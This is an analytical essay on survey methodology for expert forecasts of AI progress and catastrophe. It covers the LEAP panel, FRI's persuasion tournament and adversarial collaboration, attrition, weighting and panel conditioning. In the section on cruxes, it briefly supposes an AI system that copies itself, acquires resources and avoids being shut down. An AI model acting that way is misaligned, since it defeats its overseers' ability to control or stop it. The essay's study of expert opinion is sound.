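The blogger titotal analysed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, arguing that even a perfect reasoner would give different numbers for the probability of rapid progress, how the panel as a whole will vote, and the percentage who will choose "rapid". In titotal's view, many respondents probably misread the question too. If so, the 23% average mixes forecasts of a vote with ordinary probabilities, and no formula can separate the two.

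Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves, calling even the slowest one extremely aggressive. Murphy and colleagues described that scenario as a plateau near current capabilities, so the two sides disagree about how much new progress it involves. Panelists who expect much less progress than the "slow" scenario describes still have to assign their votes somewhere, and "slow" is the closest match. The 28% may therefore include them.

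FRI accepted the point about wording after titotal contacted them. It revised both the report and the forum post to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say progress best matches the rapid scenario. The question and the numbers stayed the same.

*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) makes a similar complaint about FRI's post on the fifth wave, arguing that it left out nuance from the full report on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, its complaint, the 23% and the title about timelines are all reasons to read the exact questions before comparing headlines from different waves.

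The question is harder to correct than the report. If FRI keeps the old wording, the next answer will be comparable with the first. As long as a and b stay the same, the probability of rapid progress changes by the change in the answer divided by (a − b), so on the middle row of the table, a 7-point rise in the answer implies a 10-point rise in the probability. However, panelists who misread the question in 2025 may since have followed the argument about it. If they read it correctly next time, their answers will change even if their beliefs don't.

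If FRI replaces the wording with a direct question about probability, the new answers will be clearer, but the series will have to start over. Rewriting the scenarios would interrupt more series, because the catastrophe questions also depend on them.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids part of the problem because FRI asked for the chance that *more than half* of panelists will agree. This still relies on a vote, but the forecast is about a single event that either happens or doesn't, so the two panelists who both answered 23% would no longer give the same answer.

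FRI could also join an old series to a new one by giving the old wording to a random half of the panel and the new wording to the other half. AI Impacts split its respondents this way for its question about safety research. With 200 experts and a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated effect of the wording would have a standard error of √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or 2.8 points. Every later comparison across the join would include that error, which is large if the trend is only a few points.

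A panel that answers every month allows a more precise version. Half the members get the old wording in one wave and the new wording in the next, and the other half get them in the opposite order. The analysis compares each person's two answers, and averaging the results from the two halves cancels out any real change of opinion between the waves. If the gap between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error falls to about 1.1. The main risk is that people remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the effect of the new wording look smaller than it is.

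## What have smaller studies that re-asked the same people found?

By October 2026, LEAP had asked its members about catastrophe only once. FRI had already asked two smaller groups that question repeatedly: the 169 people in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and 22 people with opposing views on AI whom it brought together in 2023. In both studies, participants tried to persuade each other between their first and last answers. The closest thing to a record over several years is a compilation from April 2026, which tracks when named people expect AGI but not their estimates of risk.

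### The persuasion tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), said they would work in teams on explanations persuasive enough to change other people's views. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could revise them until 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

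FRI offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. For events too distant to score, it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. Sceptics who wanted the prize had to work out what the worried experts believed, which gave them a reason to read those experts' arguments but no extra reward for agreeing with them.

These were the tournament's median forecasts for AI:

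| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had materially moved the other.

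They thought this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians who patiently weighed evidence, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views once events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. However, someone who thinks AI will be fairly harmless until it surpasses humans, and very dangerous afterwards, would give the same answers. They also found that the strongest believers overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is harder to explain without confirmation bias.

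Participants gave more mundane explanations. In comments under FRI's announcement, one blamed the slow written threads, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. Each team had about a dozen members, most of them using anonymous usernames. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks and was spread too thin across 59 questions.

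Many participants also dropped out. A reader of the full report, commenting on the same announcement, cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those rates apply to all 169 participants, about 110 finished, and any before-and-after comparison can cover only about half of the experts.

Very small probabilities can also shift without any persuasion. In one of the tournament's surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% instead of 0.38%. The same people may not have answered both times, but a gap of that size is a reason not to read much into a change of a tenth of a percentage point.

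### Did the better forecasters have different views on risk?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, in competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

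| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected AI to win the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. But the experts did worse on carbon capture. They had expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

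Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than both a forecast of no change and one that extended the current trend.

FRI then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The better forecasters gave neither higher nor lower risk estimates than the others, so trusting them would not settle the dispute.

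The null result is also fairly weak evidence that accuracy and risk beliefs are unrelated, because the 38 questions were a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, on which nearly everyone scores well, and the rest mixed AI with bioweapons and hydrogen prices. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. It includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

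The follow-up graded the 2022 forecasts without collecting new ones. Superforecasters who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance had good reason to reconsider their views on AI progress, but FRI's results don't show whether any did, or whether doing so changed their views on extinction risk.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the tournament's format was at fault, or whether the arguments for worrying about AI had never properly reached the superforecasters. They gave fewer people much more time and used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to summarise each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

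The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Its 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. The researchers expected every worried participant to give a figure above 10%.

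The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could make this century decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The forecast in dispute was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

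| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in log-odds.

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, five did not change them, and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Excluding that correction, 15 of the 22 participants revised their forecasts, but the medians do not show most of these changes.

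The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, and one person can account for the fall. Across eleven forecasts, a drop of 0.08 percentage points in the mean is a total drop of about 0.9 points. The sceptic who began at 3% must have come down by at least one point, because nobody finished above 2%. The other ten, taken together, therefore became slightly more worried.

The same calculation matters more for the worried group, whose forecasts fell by about 51 points in total. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said governments and the public had responded to AI better than they expected. These three went from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, a combined 38 points, or about three-quarters of the fall. They were reacting to outside events, not to anything from the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, politicians had begun to talk about regulation, and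 one of the three mentioned a public statement by leading figures in the field.

Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the question didn't count, so their forecast fell even though they may have been just as afraid of AI. The third gave no reason.

Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own disputes report a similar lack of conversions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of them said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Asking for a number picks up changes that few people would call changing their minds, such as a drop from 21% to 18%.

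The sceptics were also answering for at least the second time since 2022. All of them had given answers below 1% in the tournament, but by April 2023 at least one gave 3%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain the rise, but so could the new question, which covered collapse as well as extinction. FRI had also picked these people for their low answers, so some of them would have given higher answers later through noise alone.

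### What would change their minds?

Participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the best ones, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happened.

Suppose a worried participant starts at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will go up to 29.7%. The two outcomes have to average out to her present view,

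0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

and on average she expects to move by 7.5 points. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of such a question against an imaginary oracle that simply announces whether AI will cause the catastrophe. This one would be about 5% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative.

One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

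The answers to most other questions would change only one side's views. The worried group's best cruxes were about research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities made poor cruxes, although much of the public debate is about them. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

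The two sides disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. For a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the median was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics' 0.12% for 2100 is therefore compatible with substantial concern about AI, mostly about later centuries.

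### Public forecasters from 2023 to 2026

A forecaster made the April 2026 compilation to separate changes in people's views from changes in who was included. It tracks individuals who have published at least two dates for AGI with some indication of their uncertainty. The forecaster counted a forecast if it defined AGI as roughly the point at which most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer, and acknowledged applying this test generously.

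Between 2023 and 2024 most of these people moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025 most revisions were to later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed their dates back, as did Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, whose record on LEAP's early questions was described above, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier, including the compiler.

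If this is right, two surveys of these people in 2024 and 2026 could have missed two reversals in between. But the dates are rough, because the compiler rounded every forecast to one of four moments: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. A forecast from August 2025 appears as late 2025, so readers can't tell from the chart whether someone revised before or after a particular model came out.

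The compiler also had to guess many of the ranges, because some people publish something other than an 80% interval. Suppose someone writing at the start of 2026 gives AGI a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. If the probabilities follow a symmetrical bell curve, the chance reaches 90% in 2034. If they follow a lopsided curve with a long tail (a lognormal), it reaches 90% in 2041. Both curves fit the published forecast, so the chart is poor evidence on whether people have become more certain.

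The choice of people is a bigger problem. Those who publish dates for AGI tend to think about it for a living, and many have a public position to defend or a company to run. They are also more likely to publish a date when they have changed their mind than when they haven't, so a record of published revisions misses many cases where views stayed the same. Even if everyone who revised their date moved it earlier, most people may not have revised theirs at all.

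The people in the compilation also didn't revise their dates independently. They follow the same news and each other, and the compiler took other people's revisions as a reason to revise too. One entry, the Metaculus community, is the combined forecast of whoever is active on that website. In 2025 its date also moved later, but that could partly reflect a change in who was forecasting, which is the problem the compilation was meant to avoid.

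### Why debate cannot stand in for events

Debate presents arguments and evidence that already exist, so even a reasonable person who has heard most of them before should change very little. The same person can still revise sharply after a year of surprising news, because events provide new evidence that nobody had during eight weeks of debate. One XPT participant, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, wrote after the results came out that their estimate would now be in the 30s and that seeing the other participants' views had hardly mattered.

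Superforecasters as a group may behave the same way. They barely moved towards the experts in the XPT, but over nine months in LEAP, with no organised debate, they raised their rating of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. The questions and some of the people differed between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Extrapolating from a change of opinion during a debate gives implausible results. The worried group's median fell by five points in two months, and at that rate it would have reached zero before the end of January 2024. Persuasion can also wear off once people return to their usual colleagues, and researchers would have to question them again later to find out whether it had.

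Even over eight weeks, the effects of outside events were hard to separate from those of the debate. A control group would have helped. If 11 equally worried people had skipped the discussions and their median had still fallen from 25% to 21%, the debate would have accounted for about one point of the actual five-point drop. Rosenberg and colleagues had only the participants' own explanations, which are useful but depend on people knowing why they changed their minds.

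No follow-up has filled the gap. None of the posts that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published on the Effective Altruism Forum between July 2023 and November 2025 announces a new round with the participants of either study. Surveying the 22 again would be cheap, and it would be unusually informative because they have already given numerical estimates of how they would respond to certain events. If METR does find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, FRI could check whether the sceptics become as worried as they said they would.

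## Who joins a panel, who leaves, and how does that distort the trend?

If FRI went back to those 22 people, some would probably not reply. Every panel loses members this way, and it also lacks everyone who turned down the first invitation. Researchers have earlier answers from people who leave, but they know much less about people who never joined, usually a much larger group.

### Who joined LEAP

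FRI drew up LEAP's sampling frame from the four professions it wanted on the panel, and invited more people when too few replied. Murphy and colleagues give the numbers:

| Sampled as | Full frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy specialists | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

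Referrals and other additions brought the number of experts to 339. FRI asked the experts it had invited to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This was sensible, because people who recommend only their allies can fill a panel with one school of thought. Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 FRI invited took part.

A response rate of 7% doesn't bias the results if the people who reply hold similar beliefs to those who don't. Nobody can check this directly, so Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with the people FRI had first invited. The two groups had similar experience (50% of respondents and 56% of invitees had worked in their field for more than ten years), and the top-cited computer scientists who responded had nearly as many citations as those invited.

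People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invitees but 8% of the respondents. On these figures, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to end up in the panel, and laboratory staff were about 0.4 times as likely as others. Some respondents came from later invitations and referrals, so the gaps don't only reflect who was willing to reply.

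The number of experts with ties to effective altruism and the shortage of laboratory staff both matter for beliefs about risk. FRI counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having ties to effective altruism, so that group includes many people whose jobs centre on concerns about AI. FRI also invited laboratory staff, but most didn't join. ESPAI's organisers suspect a similar shortage in their own samples.

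FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or $166.67 for each one they complete. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and so earns about $227 an hour. Superforecasters take 90 minutes and earn about $56 an hour. The expert rate is generous for a survey, but it probably matters less to an engineer at a leading AI company than to a doctoral student. Because FRI pays for each survey separately, a member who quits loses only future payments and chances at prizes.

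### What raking can and cannot correct

To make up for these differences, FRI weights the experts' answers using a method called *raking*. An analyst chooses some traits, looks up how common each one is in the target group, and adjusts the respondents' weights until the weighted sample matches.

With a single trait, the weight is the target share divided by the share among respondents. People with ties to effective altruism would each count as 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 of a person, and everyone else as 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19. With several traits, the analyst adjusts for one at a time. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so a computer cycles through the traits until the weighted shares match the targets for all of them.

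The table below applies this to 100 respondents and two traits. The totals (28 with ties to effective altruism and 8 at top laboratories) come from LEAP, but the overlap between the groups is invented.

| Respondents | Number | Weight after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism ties, top laboratory | 4 | 1.19 |
| Effective altruism ties, elsewhere | 24 | 0.38 |
| No such ties, top laboratory | 4 | 3.31 |
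| No such ties, elsewhere | 68 | 1.07 |

The weighted shares are now 14% and 18%, as intended. But four people each count more than three times, and if one of them misreads a question, the mistake counts more than three times as well. A standard formula for the resulting loss of precision is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights),

which gives 76 here. The 100 weighted answers are about as precise as 76 unweighted ones.

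FRI weights its panel by raking on experience, age, gender, continent, education, ties to effective altruism and work at a top laboratory, and gives each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight. In the first wave, weighting reduced the share of panelists with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, a little below the target, and raised the share working at top laboratories from 8% to 16%.

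Weighting hardly changed the forecasts. In each of the first three waves, its typical effect on the experts' median was zero, and the largest shift on any question was 0.38 standard deviations. Murphy and colleagues concluded that their headline results did not depend on the weights. This is reassuring for general progress, science and adoption, the topics of those waves, but much less so for catastrophe, which FRI first asked about in the ninth wave. People with ties to effective altruism seem most likely to differ from their colleagues on that topic.

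Raking also can't correct for traits that nobody measured. Suppose the laboratory staff who accept FRI's invitation are more worried about AI than the colleagues who ignore it. Raking gives their answers extra weight, so it could make the estimate of worry less accurate. Some panelists skip questions because they have inside information, and weighting can't recover the answers they would have given.

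Raking helps track change mainly because FRI can use the same targets in every wave. If laboratory staff gradually stop answering, those who remain get larger weights, and the weighted mix of professions and affiliations stays about the same. A trend in the weighted average is then unlikely to come from a change in that mix, though it could come from a change in anything else.

### How many people have stayed?

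Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% after the first wave and by another 4% after the second. These percentages don't match the reported numbers of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts. If 277 remained after a 23% fall, about 360 must have answered the first wave, but only 339 answered any of the first three waves.

Both percentages most likely describe all respondents, including the public. Murphy and colleagues also give the fall in respondents after the second wave for each group: 1.7% for economists, 4.7% for computer scientists, 5.3% for industry staff, 7.2% for policy specialists, 3.5% for superforecasters and 3.8% for the public. These rates imply a loss of about 14 experts, or 5%, from the second wave. Including superforecasters and the public gives the published overall fall of 4.0%.

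The 23% fits the same explanation. Altogether, 1,357 people answered the second wave, 77% of about 1,760, and roughly 1,800 people answered at least one of the first three waves. The number of experts therefore fell by at most 18% after the first wave, from 339 to 277.

| Wave | Fielded | Experts | Superforecasters | Both groups | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | at most 339 | at most 60 | at most 399 | at most about 1,400 |
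| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | 277 | 58 | 335 | 1,022 |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | about 263 | about 56 | about 319 | about 983 |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | — | — | at least 264 | — |

The third-wave figures come from applying the percentages to the second-wave figures. The 264 in the last row are the matched respondents for the repeated question.

These 264 people are 66% of the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. The true retention rate is at least that high, because the 399 include anyone who missed the first wave and so couldn't have answered both times. For comparison, 24% of the first ESPAI respondents, who had no standing arrangement to take part again, replied when researchers wrote to them three years later, in 2019.

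Experts from industry were the least likely to join and to keep answering. Of the industry experts who took part at some point in the first three waves, 75% answered the second, compared with 82% of policy specialists, 83% of computer scientists and 88% of economists. If this continues, the panel will represent the views of people who build AI systems less well each year.

### What leavers do to a measured change

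Let *a* be the share of the original panel that has left (the attrition rate). The change for the original panel as a whole is

true change = (1 − a) × change among stayers + a × change among leavers.

A report that uses only matched respondents gives the change among stayers. Subtracting the true change from it leaves the error:

error = a × (change among stayers − change among leavers).

The error from people leaving the panel is small if few leave or if those who leave change their minds by about as much as those who stay.

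Among experts who answered both times, the mean rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels. Given the combined figure for experts and superforecasters, at most 34% of the original experts could have left. If 34% left and their views did not change, the mean for all the original experts rose by 0.66 × 0.20, or 0.13. If the leavers' mean rose by 0.39, as the superforecasters' did, the overall rise was 0.26. The leavers' mean would have to have fallen by 0.39 to cancel the rise completely.

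Attrition alone probably doesn't explain the rise. For that, the people who stopped answering would have to have become much less impressed by AI while everyone else became more impressed, and it is hard to see why they would. But attrition could easily have changed the size of the rise by a third.

The same formula applies to people who never joined, who make up 93% of LEAP's frame. If the 7% who took part had all raised their ratings by 0.20 and nobody else had changed their views, the average for the whole frame would have risen by only 0.014. Non-members read much the same news as members, so many of them probably changed their views too, but LEAP can't show whether they did.

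### Leaving because of a belief, and leaving because it changed

The error formula has no term for how worried people were at the start. A panel can therefore lose most of its worried members and still measure the change correctly, as long as their worry changed by the same amount as everyone else's.

Suppose five researchers on a panel put the risk of catastrophe at 4% and five put it at 20%. A year later, all ten have raised their estimates by two percentage points, but four of the five who said 20% have stopped answering. Comparing the remaining six with their own earlier answers correctly shows a rise of two points. But comparing the average of all ten first answers, 12%, with the average of the six second answers, 8.7%, shows a fall of 3.3 points, even though everyone became more worried.

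The matched comparison is less reliable if the size of a change depends on the starting point. Suppose each researcher's estimate had risen by half, from 4% to 6% or from 20% to 30%. The average would have risen by six points for all ten researchers but by only 3.3 for the six who remained. Working in log-odds would help, because estimates starting at 4% and 20% would rise by similar amounts on that scale (0.43 and 0.54).

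A more serious problem arises when people leave *because* they have changed their minds. Suppose 100 researchers all start with a risk estimate of 10%. Over the year, 50 go up to 14% and 50 down to 6%, so the average stays at 10%. Thirty of those who went down decide the subject is overblown and stop answering surveys about it. Among the 70 who remain, the average has risen by 1.7 points.

The first-wave data would not reveal this, because the leavers and the stayers gave identical answers. An analyst who compared the two groups' first-wave answers, a common test for attrition bias, might wrongly conclude that attrition had not distorted the trend.

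More repetitions would provide a better test. If FRI asks a question three times, it can check whether people who left after the second survey had changed their answers between the first two differently from people who stayed. If those who left were already becoming less worried, the later trend among those who stayed is probably too high. This test still misses people whose views changed only after their last survey.

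### Economic forecasters who come and go

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters, has had the same difficulty for decades. Engelberg, Manski and Williams counted how many members joined and left between 1992 and 2006 in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2009; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2011).

An average of about 34 forecasters answered each quarter. Of these, about nine did not answer a year later, and about ten others answered instead. A one-year comparison therefore involved about 43 or 44 people, of whom only about 25 answered both times.

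In February 2008, the Philadelphia Fed announced that its 50 forecasters had cut their growth projection for the current quarter from 2.2% to 0.7%. But eight of the 50 hadn't taken part in the previous survey, and six people who had taken part in it had dropped out. In the extreme case, all six who left could have been optimists and all eight who joined pessimists. This turnover probably doesn't explain all of such a large cut, but readers of the announcement couldn't tell how much it explained.

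In 2004, staff at the Philadelphia Fed considered setting up an experimental panel of forecasters who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that no one had.

Turnover matters more because forecasters are not interchangeable. Engelberg and colleagues used the probabilities that forecasters gave for different ranges of inflation to calculate each person's median forecast and uncertainty, measured as the width of the middle half of the distribution. Differences in uncertainty lasted for years. The correlation between a forecaster's uncertainty in two surveys was 0.59 when the surveys were one year apart and still 0.55 when they were four years apart. For median forecasts, it fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

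Engelberg and colleagues then calculated the yearly change in two ways, for everyone who answered and for only those who had answered both times. The two series were almost identical for the median forecasts, but for uncertainty they sometimes moved in opposite directions. In 1998–99 and 2001–02, the forecasters who answered both times became more certain about inflation, while respondents as a whole appeared to become less certain.

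This contrast suggests that a change of membership risks distorting the trend when people differ in lasting ways, because replacing one member with another can then shift the average more than a year of news does. Estimates of catastrophic risk look more like the uncertainty measure than the inflation forecasts, since the sceptics and the worried participants in FRI's 2023 debate were still far apart after eight weeks. But eight weeks is a short time, and nobody has measured how long such differences last among AI experts.

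Engelberg and colleagues advise against measuring changes in forecasters' expectations by averaging the answers of whoever happens to respond. They recommend tracking individuals instead, for example by drawing an arrow on a chart from each person's earlier forecast to their later one. In their chart for the weeks around 11 September 2001, nearly everyone lowered their forecast for economic growth, but some forecasters became more certain and others less. If researchers want a single number, Engelberg and colleagues recommend calculating it for a group whose membership doesn't change.

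They also reported that 83% of the forecasters who answered in one quarter answered in the next, and 83% answered a year later. Half of those who missed a quarter returned for the next one. Some of the people missing from LEAP's eighth wave may likewise have been busy that month, and FRI could reduce its attrition by asking them the repeated question when they next take part.

### Weighting the people who stay

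An analyst who can't recover the missing answers can give more weight to the stayers who most resemble the people who left. Each stayer's *attrition weight* is one divided by their estimated probability of staying, so the answers of someone with a 50% probability count twice.

Suppose a panel has 60 sceptical members and 40 worried ones. A year later, 54 of the sceptics (90%) and 20 of the worried members (50%) answer again. Among those who answer again, the sceptics have raised their estimates by an average of one point and the worried members by six.

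The plain average change among the 74 stayers is

(54 × 1 + 20 × 6) ÷ 74 = 2.4 points.

With attrition weights, each remaining sceptic counts as 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 people and each remaining worried member as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The two groups return to their original sizes, and the average becomes

(60 × 1 + 40 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3 points.

The weighted figure is correct if the worried people who left changed as much as the worried people who stayed. It is wrong in the example where 30 researchers left because they had stopped worrying, since everyone in that example started at 10% and would have received the same weight.

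Attrition weights can use much better information than the weights that correct for who joined. FRI knows only a few facts about people who never joined, such as their employer and age, but it has the forecasts and written reasons of everyone who answered once and later left. FRI's list of raking traits doesn't include first-wave forecasts. Adding them would be an easy way to improve its trend estimates, though every extra trait makes the weights more uneven and the estimates less precise.

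### Bounds that assume nothing about leavers

Engelberg and colleagues also show what can be concluded without assuming that leavers resemble stayers. They fill in the missing answers with the lowest possible values, then with the highest, and report both results. The true value must lie between these *worst-case bounds*.

When the estimate is the percentage of people who gave an answer, the gap between its lower and upper bounds equals the share of people who are missing. In LEAP's eighth wave, 53% of the matched experts thought AI would most probably be a "technology of the century". If 34% of the original experts are missing, the stayers who gave that answer make up 0.66 × 53%, or 35%, of the original group. The true share is therefore between 35% (if no leaver would have given that answer) and 69% (if all of them would have).

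Among the matched experts, 38% chose "technology of the century" in the first wave. If the same share of the leavers chose it then, the bounds would just allow for a small fall instead of a 15-point rise. But a fall would require fewer than about 9% of the leavers to choose that answer now, which seems very unlikely. Reporting how unusual the leavers would have to be to reverse the trend is often more useful than reporting the bounds.

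Engelberg and colleagues assumed, to get narrower bounds, that no missing forecast had changed by more than the largest change observed among people who answered both times. The assumption is mild, and the bounds remained wide because so many answers were missing.

Dropout also makes the median uncertain. Suppose 34 of 100 members have left. The full group's median would be at about the 24th percentile of the remaining members' answers if all 34 would have given very low answers, and at about the 76th if they would have given very high ones. So after a panel loses a third of its members, we can be certain only that the original group's median lies somewhere in the middle half of the answers still received.

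Once more than half of a panel has left, the full panel's median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what the missing people believe. FRI's 2022 tournament reportedly lost 51% of its experts in a few months.

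## Does answering repeatedly change the answers?

*Panel conditioning* is any change in people's answers or beliefs caused by taking part in earlier waves of a panel. Sometimes the survey changes what people believe. For example, an economist who has just estimated AI's electricity use might read up on data centres and give a different figure the next time. Sometimes it changes only what they report, because they get used to the format, learn to hurry, or repeat last year's number to look consistent.

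It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a respondent's belief has changed or her earlier answer was careless. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% in one wave and 3% in the next may have thought it over and become less worried, or she may have believed 3% all along and, in the first wave, typed the first round number that came to mind.

### Inflation forecasts at the New York Fed

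The clearest evidence of a large effect comes from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run every month since 2013. About 1,300 households take part each month, and each can stay for up to twelve months in a row. About 150 of them are new each month, so every monthly sample includes people with anywhere from one to twelve months of experience.

Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, used this rotation to estimate what experience does. Their regression is

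answer = effect of survey experience + person effect + time effect + error.

The person effect accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to expect high inflation. The time effect accounts for news that reached everyone in the same period. The remaining effect is the average difference between someone's first answer and their second, third and later answers. Kim and Binder used only people who completed all twelve interviews, to keep dropout from distorting the result.

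Respondents' inflation expectations for the next year fell by 1.2 percentage points after one interview. By the twelfth interview, they had fallen by 2.6 points, and respondents were 34% less uncertain. The results were similar for people who skipped months or left early, so the changes weren't limited to the most dedicated respondents.

People who knew less to begin with changed their answers more. The quarter of respondents who were initially most uncertain cut their forecasts by about 2.2 points after the first interview, while the least uncertain quarter hardly changed theirs. The effect was smaller for people with more education or higher incomes, and much smaller for questions about people's own earnings, which they presumably follow without prompting.

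The interval between interviews seems to matter too. The Michigan Survey of Consumers interviews people twice, six months apart, and repeat respondents' forecasts were only 0.3 points lower on average. In a quarterly survey of American firms, executives' forecasts fell by 0.20 to 0.33 points after six months, compared with about 2.2 points for households in the New York survey. The executives also began with more accurate forecasts, so they had less to learn.

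### Learning about inflation, or learning to answer

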